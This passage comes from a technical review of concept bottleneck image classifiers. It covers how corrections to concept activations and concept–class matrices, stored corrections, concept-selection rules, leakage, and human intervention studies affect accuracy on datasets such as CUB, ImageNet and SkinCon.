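MM-CBM generates each class's column from the name of the class, and a person can edit the values in it. Shi and colleagues describe a photograph that the model wrongly labelled "barbershop", largely because of the concept "a sign that says barbershop", although the photograph contains no such sign. They corrected the prediction by setting this concept's value to 0 in the "barbershop" column.

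Setting the activation to 0 for this one photograph would have had much the same effect, because the model multiplies the activation by the profile value. The edit would be a poor lasting change. The error was in the activation, and the profile was sensible because a sign that says "barbershop" is excellent evidence of a barbershop. The edited model would ignore the sign on real barbershops too.

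Shi and colleagues addressed a fault in the profiles themselves by raising the value of "a customer" for "barber chair" to match its value for "barbershop". A customer in the picture no longer favours either class. Because MM-CBM normalises its scores, the change also slightly reduces what every other concept contributes to "barber chair".

In 100 images, the edit corrected five errors and introduced two, which is weak evidence that it helps. If each of the seven changes were equally likely to be for better or worse, at least five would be improvements 23% of the time.

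### Choosing the entries automatically

A person can check ten concepts for one class in half a minute, but not thousands of concepts for hundreds of classes. *Intervening in Black Box* presents CBM-HNMU, a program that chooses which entries to remove. It starts from an ordinary image network and picks out classes that the network often confuses, such as flowers that look alike. For these classes, it fits a concept–class matrix that imitates the network's scores. It then goes through labelled validation images and keeps two totals for every concept and class:

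- how much the concept lowered the class's score on images that belong to the class;
- how much the concept raised the class's score on images that the model wrongly assigned to it.

Because the scores are linear, the amount that one image adds to the second total simplifies to

(activation)² × entry

and the first total uses the same amount with the opposite sign. For the horse on dry grass that the model called a zebra, this gives 0.9² × 2 = 1.62 for dry grass, 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 for hooves and 0.1² × 2 = 0.02 for stripes. The program then sets the entries with the highest totals to 0, choosing up to half of them from each list.

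Dry grass correctly ranks first, but hooves rank second, so a program that removes the top two concepts from this list would also stop hooves from counting towards "zebra". The second total includes only mistakes and leaves out the correct predictions that an entry supports.

CBM-HNMU transfers the edit back to the original network through distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. It does not use the edited matrix as the final classifier because, on CUB, a concept bottleneck model built on the same network reached only 54.5% accuracy, compared with 62.4% for the network itself. During distillation, the network learns to match the edited model on the confused classes and its own earlier predictions on all the others. This training takes ten passes through the validation images, so the resulting accuracy figures are not evidence about editing without retraining.

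Across six network designs and up to five image collections, the gains ranged from 0.17 to 2.64 percentage points and averaged about 1. A control experiment suggests that the choice of concepts accounts for only part of this. When the researchers removed random concepts and then distilled, accuracy still rose by an average of 0.30 points over six comparisons, compared with 0.72 when the program chose the concepts. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra training. The flower results also suggest this, since 23 of the 51 test images that one retrained network corrected had nothing to do with the classes whose entries the program had edited.

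The program's results were fairly stable when it edited fewer than a quarter of the classes, but became much worse when it edited all of them.

### Species with almost the same concepts

Editing the matrix can't separate two images with identical activations, because cW + b gives both the same scores. In *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*, Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024) report that their model had particular trouble on CUB telling California gulls from Western gulls and common terns from Arctic terns. Within each pair, the activations were nearly identical, and even the annotated concept values were very similar.

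They therefore added 32 concepts for each of the four species to the original 312, then retrained the existing classifier together with a small new one that covers only these species.

| Species | Test images | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| California gull | 30 | 27 | 14 |
| Western gull | 30 | 15 | 9 |
| Common tern | 30 | 21 | 11 |
| Arctic tern | 29 | 3 | 2 |

The model mistook 4 California gulls for Western gulls, down from 13, and 6 common terns for Arctic terns, down from 12. Selvaraj and colleagues call the procedure a class-level intervention, but it involves new concepts and training. They chose the species based on the model's errors on the test set and measured the improvement on the same images, which may make the gain look larger than it would be on new photographs.

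Overall accuracy rose from 81.45% to 82.57%, which means about 65 more images were classified correctly. The four species account for only 30 of these. The others belong to species that received no new concepts of their own, so retraining the existing classifier probably helped as well.

### Storing corrections instead of editing the matrix

A concept predictor may make the same mistake repeatedly, for instance by missing stripes in the shade. Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, address such errors with CB2M, a concept bottleneck model with a memory. When a person corrects an image, the program stores the values she supplied together with the image's encoding z, the list of numbers that enters the last layer of the concept predictor. For a new image with encoding z′, it finds the nearest stored encoding. If the distance between them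 is small enough,

‖z′ − z‖ ≤ t

the program copies the stored corrections into the new image's activations and runs the label predictor. Otherwise the model makes its prediction as usual. Steinmann and colleagues choose the largest threshold t at which reusing corrections does not lower accuracy on the images used for tuning.

A matrix edit affects every image in which the concept is active, whereas a stored correction affects only images that resemble the corrected one. If a person sets stripes to 1 for a zebra under a tree, the program may do the same for the next zebra there. But if a horse under that tree has a similar encoding, the program would set stripes to 1 for the horse too.

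The experiments used simulated corrections. In two of them, the concepts were the digits 0 to 9 and the classes were "odd" and "even". The model in one had seen very few 9s in training, and the model in the other had learned to rely on misleading colours. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned each model on the data behind the stored corrections.

| Test images | No memory | CB2M | Fine-tuned model |
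|---|---|---|---|
| Altered CUB photographs | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| Handwritten digits, few 9s in training | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Coloured digits | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% |

Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 88.7% on the bird photographs that received a stored correction. Since overall accuracy rose by only 4.3 points, these must have made up about 5% of the photographs, although the model had misclassified 35%. The test was also easy, because the memory held corrections for the original photographs and the test images were copies of these with added blur, noise or changes in colour. The result shows that CB2M can match a photograph to an altered copy, but not that correcting the model on one crow helps it classify another.

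The digit experiments are more informative because they apply the corrections to different images. In a further test, a model trained on handwritten digits classified photographs of house numbers. The memory raised its accuracy from 51.0%, about chance level, to 57.3%.

Fine-tuning was more accurate in two of the three comparisons, but a memory is easier to manage. A new correction takes effect immediately, and a person can inspect the stored corrections and delete a wrong one. Removing the influence of one example from a fine-tuned network is much harder. Being able to delete corrections matters because, as Steinmann and colleagues warn, a malicious user could store false ones.

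The memory can also help people decide which images to check, by flagging those that resemble several earlier mistakes. On CUB, this method ranked a random mistake as more suspicious than a random correct prediction 84.8% of the time, about the same as the usual method of flagging predictions with a low class probability, at 83.7%. In a version of CUB where a coloured patch indicated the species during training but was absent from the test, the memory method scored 85.1% and the usual method 77.4%.

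### Choosing and testing a lasting edit

Correcting a wrong activation affects only that image, but changing the matrix to make up for it can cause new errors on other images. Without dry grass as a concept, the zebra with faint stripes scores 1.5 for "zebra" and 2.1 for "horse". Its stripes activation is only 0.3, so correcting the output through the matrix would require raising the stripes entry for "zebra" from 2 to more than 4. Now consider a horse behind a fence, with activations of 0.9 for hooves, 0.4 for stripes and 0.8 for plain coat. With the original matrix, it scores 2.5 for "horse" and 1.7 for "zebra". If the entry is raised to 4.5, its "zebra" score rises to 2.7 and it is misclassified.

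If the activations are right but the matrix gives a concept the wrong weight, as with the dry grass, a global edit is the better choice. Without global edits, the participants who spent 34 seconds on each model would have had to correct the affected images one by one. But a global edit, unlike a local one, can also spoil predictions for images that nobody is checking.

A global edit therefore needs testing on labelled images that were not used to choose it. These should include images with and without the concept, from the other classes as well as the edited one, since rescaling the "zebra" column harmed the prediction for a giraffe image. New errors and corrections should be counted separately, because a small net gain can hide many of both. Pruning needs no new training images, but checking its effects still requires test images. This check is necessary because, in the post-hoc experiments,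 removing a cue that the researchers knew to be misleading still lowered accuracy in three of ten cases.

Small tests can easily miss errors that an edit introduces. If an edit makes 1% of all predictions wrong that were previously right, a random sample of 100 images has a 37% chance of containing none of these new errors. With 500 images, the chance is below 1%.

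## How much do corrections help, in simulation and with real people?

Most of the published evidence about corrections comes from simulations in which a program takes the place of the person. For each test image, the program

1. runs the model as usual and notes the predicted class;
2. picks one concept, or a group of related ones such as all the wing colours;
3. looks up the true value in the dataset's annotations and writes it in;
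4. recomputes the class scores and notes the new answer;
5. repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has corrected every concept.

Averaging over all images gives a curve of class accuracy against the number of corrections. The curve starts at the model's accuracy without corrections. At its far end, annotations have replaced every activation, so accuracy depends only on how well the label predictor turns true concept values into a class.

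On CUB, this last step is easy because the majority vote gives each species a single list of concept values. Shin and colleagues found that the error fell to 0% once the program had corrected every concept. On SkinCon, a collection of skin photographs annotated by medical experts, about 29% of predictions were still wrong at that point.

The vote can also cause a false correction to count as an improvement. Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, but Shin and colleagues note that a few photographs show white underparts. The "true" value for those birds is still black, so an intervention reduces the error on them only when it changes the activation from what the picture shows to what is typical of the species.

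### Early results on knees and birds

In the 2020 tests by Koh and colleagues, the knee model predicted a grade from 0 to 3, so they measured the root-mean-square error, a typical distance from the true grade that counts large errors more heavily. The program corrected the ten clinical findings in a fixed order, which the researchers had chosen using separate images. Two corrections reduced the error from just over 0.4 to about 0.3, compared with 0.441 for a standard network. The independently trained model had a slightly higher error than the other two before any corrections (0.435 against 0.418), but the lowest error after the program had corrected all ten findings.

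Most of the values for the findings came from a single radiologist. Koh and colleagues say this hints that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but that only careful studies with people could show it. Radiologists also use these findings to assign the grade, so each correction gives the model part of the basis for that grade.

On CUB, the program corrected groups of concepts in random order, and accuracy rose substantially only after it had corrected several groups. Many early corrections probably concerned parts of the bird that did not distinguish it from similar species. However, these results are optimistic because they rely on species-averaged labels and error-free corrections.

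### Counting the predictions that corrections spoil

An accuracy curve shows only the net effect of corrections. In their 2026 test of MM-CBM, Shi and colleagues also measured the share of wrong predictions that became right and the share of right predictions that became wrong (collateral damage). They used the full ImageNet and CUB test sets and edited all of an image's labelled concepts at once. The main edit adds a multiple of δ to every concept labelled as present.

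| Edit | ImageNet accuracy | Errors corrected | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.74% | – | – |
| Add 0.5δ | 87.06% | 41.08% | 2.67% |
| Add δ | 84.69% | 51.06% | 7.80% |
| Add 2δ | 77.26% | 52.81% | 17.28% |
| Set all other concepts to 0 | 50.73% | 26.96% | 43.96% |
| Replace all activations with 0s and 1s | 49.41% | 45.71% | 49.76% |

| Edit | CUB accuracy | Errors corrected | Collateral damage |
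|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.46% | – | – |
| Add 0.5δ | 83.16% | 60.67% | 9.92% |
| Add δ | 77.22% | 61.12% | 17.82% |
| Add 2δ | 71.74% | 59.43% | 24.46% |
| Set all other concepts to 0 | 52.50% | 12.03% | 35.04% |
| Replace all activations with 0s and 1s | 58.64% | 54.44% | 40.07% |

On ImageNet, the mildest edit fixed about 3,750 wrong predictions and broke about 1,090 correct ones, a net gain of about 2,660. On CUB, it fixed about 830 and broke about 440, more than one for every two it fixed.

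If a is the accuracy before the edit, r the share of errors corrected and q the collateral damage, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × q

Collateral damage lowers accuracy more when a model is more accurate, because there are more right predictions to spoil. On ImageNet, right predictions outnumber wrong ones by about 4.5 to 1, so spoiling another 1% of the right predictions cancels the gain from correcting about another 4.5% of the wrong ones. Doubling the edit from 0.5δ to δ corrected another 10% of the wrong predictions but spoiled another 5% of the right ones, and accuracy fell by 2.4 points.

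### What the shuffled labels rule out

Shi and colleagues tested whether raising a handful of activations helps regardless of which concepts they belong to, for example by making the scores more decisive. They shuffled the concepts, so that an addition meant for "striped" might go to "wheels", but kept the number of additions per image the same. Over five random shuffles, accuracy averaged 81.08% on ImageNet and 53.54% on CUB, down from 81.74% and 76.46% without any edit.

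The gain therefore depends on raising the right concepts. The much larger drop on CUB may be due to its shorter concept list (370 against 4,751), since a randomly chosen bird concept is more likely to support another species.

The control does not show that a person looking at the picture could achieve the same gain. When Shi and colleagues labelled their training images, the object detector OWLv2 searched each image only for concepts that a language model had listed for its true class. In a photograph of a zebra, for example, it might have searched for stripes and hooves but never for a long neck. If they labelled the test images the same way, every added concept came from the true class's list, so the labels partly revealed the correct class.

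Another of their experiments suggests how much this could matter. For each image, they set every concept outside its list to zero, without checking whether the remaining concepts were in the picture. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 81.91% to 86.46%, a gain of 4.6 points, close to the 5.3 from the best intervention. The researchers present this test as a diagnostic, not a way to classify new images, because it relies on the annotations.

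A real person would also confirm concepts outside the list. In an audit of 453 concept-image pairs, people judged that 72.9% of the sampled strongly activated concepts outside the list were visible. Confirming them would sometimes help the wrong class. Shuffling the labels doesn't show how much the lists contributed, because it breaks the labels' link to the class as well as to the picture. A more informative control would use labels from a different photograph of the same class. If those worked just as well, the gain would come from knowing the class.

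The labels are also less reliable for some kinds of concept. People confirmed 90.7% of the audited concepts that the OWLv2 detector had marked as present. But in a separate test on 236 pairs of phrases, such as "dog jumping to catch a frisbee" and "dog resting beside a frisbee", it identified the right phrase only 53.8% of the time, when chance would be 50%.

### Removing concepts is a different test

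Some researchers edit concepts to test whether a model relies on them. Sammani and colleagues set the concepts related to a class to zero in U-F²-CBM. Shi and colleagues ran a similar test on MM-CBM by removing the three concepts that contributed most to each prediction. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 81.74% to 12.87%, compared with 47.80% when they removed three contributing concepts at random. When they kept only the top three, accuracy was 79.16%.

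These results show that the predictions depend on the concepts, as they must for an intervention to work, but not that people can repair mistakes. MM-CBM depends heavily on its concepts, yet replacing all its activations with the labels reduced its ImageNet accuracy to 49.41%.

### Which concept to correct first

Shin and colleagues compared several rules for choosing the next concept:

- *Random order* serves as the baseline.
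- *Uncertainty* picks the concept whose probability is closest to 0.5.
- *Contribution* picks the concept with the largest influence on the class outputs, measured as its activation times the outputs' sensitivity to it, summed over all classes.
- *Expected change* picks the concept whose correction is likely to alter the class probabilities most.
- *Largest error* picks the concept whose activation is furthest from the truth.

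For the expected change, the program computes the class probabilities twice, once with the concept set to 0 and once with it set to 1. If p is the predicted probability of the concept, then

expected change = (1 − p) × D(ŷ₀, ŷ) + p × D(ŷ₁, ŷ)

Here ŷ contains the current class probabilities, and ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ contain the two alternatives. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two lists of probabilities differ and is zero if they are identical.

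For the zebra with faint stripes, the rules give these values:

| Concept | Activation | Distance from 0.5 | Contribution | Expected change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooves | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Stripes | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.7 |
| Plain coat | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.11 | 0.6 |
| Long neck | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.1 |

The uncertainty and expected change rules both pick "plain coat" first. Setting it to 0 makes "zebra" win, with 1.5 points to 1.1 for "giraffe". Picking the concept with the largest error would select "stripes", but this requires knowing the true values, so the rule only indicates what a perfect choice could achieve. The contribution rule, calculated here from the class scores, picks "hooves", although correcting that concept cannot change the answer.

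Choosing concepts by uncertainty can waste a check in the same way. If grass hid the animal's feet and the hooves activation were 0.5, that rule would put hooves first. The expected change would still be zero, because all three classes have the same entry for hooves.

On CUB, Shin and colleagues had to correct 43 concepts to halve the error when they chose them in random order, but only 12 when they chose by uncertainty. When they corrected whole groups of concepts, they needed 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 by uncertainty. Good selection therefore saves less effort when a person can correct a whole group at once, such as all the colours of a wing. On SkinCon, choosing by expected change worked best, but its advantage over random order was smaller.

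No rule for choosing which concept to correct was best in every setting. Picking the concept expected to reduce uncertainty about the class most did worse than random order when the two parts of the model had been trained sequentially or jointly. Dividing a fixed number of corrections among a batch of images usually worked better than giving every image the same number, because difficult images could receive more.

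Some rules need more computation than others. Shin and colleagues estimate the cost of making n corrections as

cost = G + N × F + n × H

where G is the cost of running the concept predictor once, F that of running the label predictor once, and H that of having a person check one concept. The number of label predictor runs, N, is 1 for random order and uncertainty, and 2k + 2 for expected change in a model with k concepts. With 112 concepts, that is 226 runs. If the concept predictor takes 100 times as long as the label predictor, those runs take about as long as 2.3 runs of the concept predictor, which is negligible beside a person's time. At 5 seconds per check, 43 checks take over three and a half minutes and 12 take one minute. Random order becomes the better choice only if a person's check costs less than running the network, a case that the researchers call hypothetical.

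### A corrector who makes mistakes

No human corrects concepts perfectly, as the program in these simulations does. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) compare a perfect corrector with fallible ones. They generate drawings of two types of robot, "Glorp" and "Drent", which differ in body parts such as the head, feet and knees. Because they wrote the rule that assigns the types, they know the true value of every concept. For each robot, the program may correct up to one, up to three or all of the uncertain concepts, starting with those most likely to change the prediction.

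They tested three correctors: a perfect one, a simulated expert who is right 80% of the time on every concept, and a language model that examines the picture. These are the results for an ordinary concept bottleneck model that uses exactly the concepts in the rule:

| Corrector | No corrections | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
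| Language model | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

A standard network reached 88% on the same task. The concept bottleneck model beat that with one perfect correction per robot, which produced almost the entire gain. The simulated expert's first correction also helped, but further corrections made the model worse.

On average, a correction makes a concept more accurate only if the corrector is right about that concept more often than the model is. The model recognised knees no better than chance, so an expert who was right 80% of the time improved on it. For a concept the model already gets right 90% of the time, the same expert would introduce more errors than she removed.

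The language model was also right about 80% of the time overall, but its mistakes were concentrated on the knees, where its answers were no better than guesses. Across this set of concepts and a second one, it achieved 11% of the gain from perfect corrections, compared with 42% for the simulated expert. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped the two correctors' answers about knees, their gains swapped too. A corrector's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much she can help, because she needs to be good at the concepts that the bottleneck model gets wrong.

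The model's accuracy before any correction can also be misleading. The researchers trained a version in which the weight for knees could not be negative, although the true weight was, and the learned weight became zero. The knee activation was pure guesswork, so ignoring it made this version more accurate before correction. But correcting every concept raised its accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the unconstrained model, which ended up more accurate.

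The second set of concepts lacked some of the foot shapes in the test images. With that set, even perfect corrections left the ordinary model about 2 points below the standard network. When CLIP had labelled the concepts for training, perfect corrections reduced the model's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%, because they erased other information in its activations. The energy-based model fell from 87.3% to 85.0% after one perfect correction but reached 91.0% after all of them. This fits the earlier finding by Xu, Weng and colleagues that a few corrections help it little.

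### When checking costs more than it saves

A person's time may matter more than the last few points of accuracy. Skirzyński and colleagues measure this with a model that checks completed Sudoku boards. It has 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block that must contain every digit exactly once. The model must be right on 99% of the boards it classifies and passes the others to a person. She can then check some of the concepts, after which the model may be certain enough to decide. The measure is

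work saved = share of boards the model classifies − average share of concepts the person checks

For the ordinary concept bottleneck model, the results were:

| Concepts checked per uncertain board | Boards classified, sharp images | Work saved, sharp images | Boards classified, blurred images | Work saved, blurred images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 79.8% | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| Up to 1 | 81.8% | 81.0% | 64.7% | 63.2% |
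| Up to 3 | 84.0% | 81.9% | 70.6% | 66.6% |
| All | 88.5% | 74.5% | 88.5% | 66.6% |

Checking everything let the model classify the most boards, but on sharp images it took more work than it saved. The figures vary between training runs, with standard errors of up to 12 points on the sharp images, so the small gains there are uncertain. The standard network could classify only 2.6% of the sharp boards at the required accuracy.

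Blurring the images made each concept only slightly less accurate, but a valid board needs all 27 concepts to be right. If each concept had an independent 1% chance of error, 24% of boards would contain at least one mistake. With a 3% chance, 56% would.

### Studies with people

In all these simulations, the program makes every correction it is allowed to make. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2026) instead gave people sliders for the concept activations, which they could use or ignore. The team ran one study with skin specialists and another with members of the public.

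The 12 specialists were doctors, consultants or trainees with expertise in dermatology. They looked at ten photographs and decided whether each one showed a malignant melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. They also saw predictions from a model trained on SkinCon, which used 22 concepts and was right about seven of the ten. Half of them also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction.

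In the other study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of blackjack each. The model read the cards and suggested a move, and the researchers judged every move against a published strategy guide. Half of the participants used a model that was right 98.9% of the time in tests, and the other half used one deliberately weakened to 81.3%. Within each half, some saw only the suggested move, some also saw the concepts, and some could edit them.

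Many people did not use the sliders. Seven of the 12 specialists used them, as did 23 of the 52 blackjack players who had them. The specialists made 93 edits, 14 of which changed the predicted diagnosis. The players made 243 edits, 29 of which changed the suggested move.

Many of the edits were probably not corrections. Furby and colleagues counted an edit as a correction if the person changed the concept only once and moved it close to 0 or 1. By this definition, 48 of the specialists' edits were corrections, and the other 45 looked like attempts to see how the model would respond. With the accurate blackjack model, 73 of 84 edits were exploratory in this way. *Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automates a similar kind of exploration. Its model can compute whether it would have given the right answer if the probabilities of certain attributes had been different.

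In most groups, the edited concepts were at least as accurate as the original ones, but the model's predictions became more accurate only with the weakened blackjack model. This result is hard to compare with the simulations because some edits were exploratory, and a person who deliberately enters a wrong value to see what happens will also make the prediction worse.

The participants' final decisions did not improve significantly either. Specialists who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who did not. With so few people, the data are compatible with a true difference of about 10 points in either direction. All the specialists had the model and the sliders, so the study can't show whether they would have done as well without them.

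Blackjack players who used the sliders with the weakened model chose the right move 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for those who had sliders but ignored them. With the accurate model, players who used the sliders did worse than those who ignored them, at 83.8% compared with 86.6%. These figures are for the groups without saliency maps. The researchers found no significant benefit from using the sliders in either of their overall comparisons.

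Showing players the concepts did help. With the accurate model, players who saw the concepts but could not edit them were right 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for those who saw only the suggested move. With the weakened model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. The improvement over both models was statistically significant. Even so, players with the accurate model would have done better by always following its suggestion.

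### Did interventions make people trust the model?

Furby and colleagues measure trust by alignment, the share of cases in which the person and the model choose the same answer. Among blackjack players, alignment was 86.7% when they used the sliders and 77.1% when they did not, a significant difference.

Part of this increase comes from how the researchers counted agreement. They recorded it if the person's choice matched any suggestion the model made before, during or after the edits, so every edit that changed the suggestion added another chance of a match. Based on the model's last suggestion alone, alignment was 83.3%, compared with 76.7% for its first suggestion in the same cases. The published figures imply 60 such cases, so the difference is four cases. A player can also move the sliders until the model's suggestion matches her own choice, which would raise alignment without increasing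 her trust in the model.

The specialists agreed with the model's first diagnosis on 81.8% of the photographs where they made no edits and 65.6% of those where they made some. Furby and colleagues conclude that the specialists who did not intervene trusted the model too much, since it was right only 70% of the time. But the specialists chose when to intervene, and may have done so mainly when they already disagreed with the diagnosis. After the edits, they still agreed with the model's last diagnosis only 65.6% of the time.

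Other studies with people also had mixed results. Furby and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which some participants could choose which parts of an image a model focused on. These participants labelled 72.7% of the images correctly, compared with 73.6% for those who saw fixed predictions. In a 2023 system by Mysore and colleagues, which recommends documents based on an editable list of the reader's interests, users' edits made the recommendations 20% to 47% more accurate. Those users were correcting statements about themselves, and had information that the model lacked. A dermatologist checking a concept in a photograph has no such advantage and may also misjudge it.

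## Why does a correct edit sometimes leave the answer wrong, or make it worse?

A correction can fail because the person misreads the image, or because a wrong relation between concepts changes other concepts incorrectly. Even when the person is right and no other concept changes, the correction can fail because of what the model learned during training or because its developers left out a concept.

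### Leakage

A jointly trained model minimises class error and concept error together. It can lower the class error by storing class information in the exact values of the activations. This adds little concept error as long as each activation stays on the right side of 0.5. Researchers call this extra information "leakage".

A hypothetical model tells horses from donkeys by a single concept, hooves. After joint training, the hooves activation is about 0.9 for horses and 0.7 for donkeys. The "horse" score is 10 times this activation, and the "donkey" score is always 8.

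| Photograph | Hooves | Horse | Donkey | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.9 | 9 | 8 | Horse |
| Donkey | 0.7 | 7 | 8 | Donkey |
| Donkey in long grass | 0.3 | 3 | 8 | Donkey |
| Any of the three, with hooves set to 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 | Horse |

The model detects the hooves in the first two photographs, since both activations are above 0.5. Yet if a person confirms the second donkey's hooves by changing the activation to 1, the answer changes from "donkey" to "horse". In the third photograph the model missed the hooves, and correcting this error also turns a right answer into a wrong one. Any value below 0.8 would have kept the answer "donkey", but a person has no reason to enter such a value unless she already knows what the animal is.

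Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage by comparing how much the predicted activation ĉ reveals about the class y with how much the true value c reveals:

leakage = I(ĉ, y) / H(y) − I(c, y) / H(y)

H(y) is the uncertainty about the class before anyone knows the concept, and I is the amount by which knowing the concept reduces it. Negative results count as 0. If half the animals are horses with a "hooves" activation of 0.9 and half are donkeys with 0.7, the activation removes all the uncertainty. The true value removes none, because both animals have hooves, so the leakage is 1, the highest possible value. A second score, for pairs of concepts, measures how much more one activation reveals about another than the true values would.

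Parisini and colleagues picked pairs of models with almost equal accuracy to show that ordinary accuracy figures don't reveal leakage. They gave each model the true value of every concept and compared its class accuracy with that of a label predictor trained on true concept values. The last column shows how many percentage points each model fell below that predictor. λ is the weight on the concept error.

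| Data | Model | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial table | Probabilities, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.0 |
| Artificial table | Raw scores, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 |
| dSprites (flat shapes) | Raw scores, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.0 |
| dSprites (flat shapes) | Raw scores, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 |
| 3dshapes (rendered objects) | Probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 |
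| 3dshapes (rendered objects) | Probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67.4 |

On 3dshapes, the label predictor trained on true values reached 100% accuracy, so the last model in the table must have fallen from 100% to about 33% once it received the true concepts. Almost all of those edits replaced activations that were already on the correct side of 0.5 with exact zeros and ones.

Across eight datasets, the leakage score's correlation with this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was statistically significant every time. An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS), trains small networks to predict one concept from the activation of another. Its correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. The researchers trained the models with very different values of λ, which makes a strong correlation easier to find than it would be among carefully tuned models.

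Raising λ reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it, and above about 10 the models often failed to learn the classes properly. Raw scores leak more than probabilities because they can hold more extra information. Using a matrix as the label predictor can also cause leakage. No matrix can solve a task like XOR from the true concept values, but joint training can encode the answer in the activations, where the matrix can use it. Parisini and colleagues compared tasks that a matrix can solve with tasks that it can't, and found more leakage in the unsolvable tasks in seven of nine comparisons. When the task isn't linear, using a matrix therefore makes it more likely that a person can't safely edit the activations.

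### Rounding and information penalties

Rounding removes this kind of leakage because 0.9 and 0.7 both become 1, so the matrix receives the same value for both. Models that round their activations and whose two parts were trained independently had leakage scores close to zero on every dataset that Parisini and colleagues tried. Rounding alone is a weaker safeguard, because a concept predictor trained with class labels could still learn to give donkeys a hooves activation of 0.4, which rounds to 0.

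A developer can round a trained model's activations without retraining it. Shin and colleagues tested this and, as they expected, found a higher error at first, because rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty. When they corrected the most uncertain concepts first, the gap to the unrounded model closed quickly.

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, keep the decimals but penalise the model for carrying too much information about the image in them. One version of their training objective is, in simplified form,

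class error + concept error + β × I(image, activations)

with β set to 0.5. In principle, information that helps to predict neither the concepts nor the class now has a cost, so training should remove it. The method needs no new annotations, but the researchers trained every model from scratch.

On CUB, adding the penalty to a jointly trained model with probabilities raised its accuracy from 70.8% to 72.6% and lowered its OIS from 4.7 to 2.0. On the animal photographs of AwA2, the same model's accuracy fell from 87.6% to 87.4%. As concepts were corrected, accuracy rose steadily in the penalised models but dipped partway through in the ordinary joint model. Averaged over the sequence of corrections, accuracy on AwA2 was 92.2% with the penalty and 84.8% without it.

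The penalty may not work as intended. It is meant to reduce the information that the activations carry about the image, but Galliamov and colleagues measured more of this information in the penalised models than in ordinary concept bottleneck models. They suggest that ordinary models discard useful information along with the rest. Even so, something other than a reduction in this information may explain why the penalised models respond better to edits.

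The OIS is also a weak measure of leakage. A model with rounded activations and independent training, which Parisini and colleagues say cannot leak, scored 3.8 on CUB, close to the joint model's 4.7. The intervention results on CUB are hard to interpret too. The penalised joint model averaged 64.6% accuracy over the sequence of corrections, below its 72.6% without any. Accuracy that only rises can't average less than its starting value, so the two figures probably come from different runs or settings.

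### A label predictor trained on the wrong values

A matrix can come to depend on the concept predictor's mistakes even when the two are trained separately. Zebras and giraffes both have an upright mane. Suppose the concept predictor detects it easily on zebras but usually misses it on giraffes, where it is small compared with the neck. Sequential training then fits the matrix to these predictions, so "upright mane" gets an entry of 2 for "zebra" and 0 for "giraffe".

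A giraffe now has activations of 0.9 for hooves, 0.1 for stripes, 0.9 for long neck and 0.1 for upright mane. With the other entries as in the zebra model, "giraffe" scores 2.7 and "zebra" 1.3. A person notices the mane and corrects its activation to 1. This raises the "zebra" score to 3.1, and the model's answer changes from "giraffe" to "zebra".

In independent training, the developer fits the matrix to the true concept values, in which both animals have a mane. The mane entry then favors neither class, so correcting the mane does no harm. The sequential model also leaks by the leakage score, because the predicted mane separates the two classes and the true one doesn't. But this leakage comes from an ordinary weakness of the concept predictor, which was never given class labels.

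Shin and colleagues found that corrections generally worked best after independent training, and they give this mismatch as the likely reason. On the SkinCon photographs, correcting concepts raised the average error of the sequential model and of both joint models, one with raw scores and one with probabilities, under every rule for choosing which concept to correct. The joint model had a low error before any correction. The researchers suspect that the dataset has too few concepts for its classes and that leakage made up for the missing ones until the corrections erased it. They did not test this explanation separately.

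Setting the concepts of hidden bird parts to 0, as Koh and colleagues do in their appendix, can cause similar harm even in a sound model. Shin and colleagues tested this on CUB images for which the model had every concept right, so true corrections would have changed nothing. Setting hidden concepts to 0 made the error more than seven times as high. A black tern still has a black wing when the wing is out of sight, so setting that concept to 0 counts as evidence against the correct class. Leaving hidden concepts at their predicted values avoids this without any training.

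### Training with simulated corrections

Independent training makes corrections safer but can lower accuracy on images that nobody corrects. In the CUB tests of *Learning to Receive Help*, an independently trained model reached 60.3% accuracy without corrections, while a joint model with probabilities reached 75.0% and one with raw scores reached 78.2%. Koh and colleagues found a gap of only about 4 points, so the loss depends heavily on the setup.

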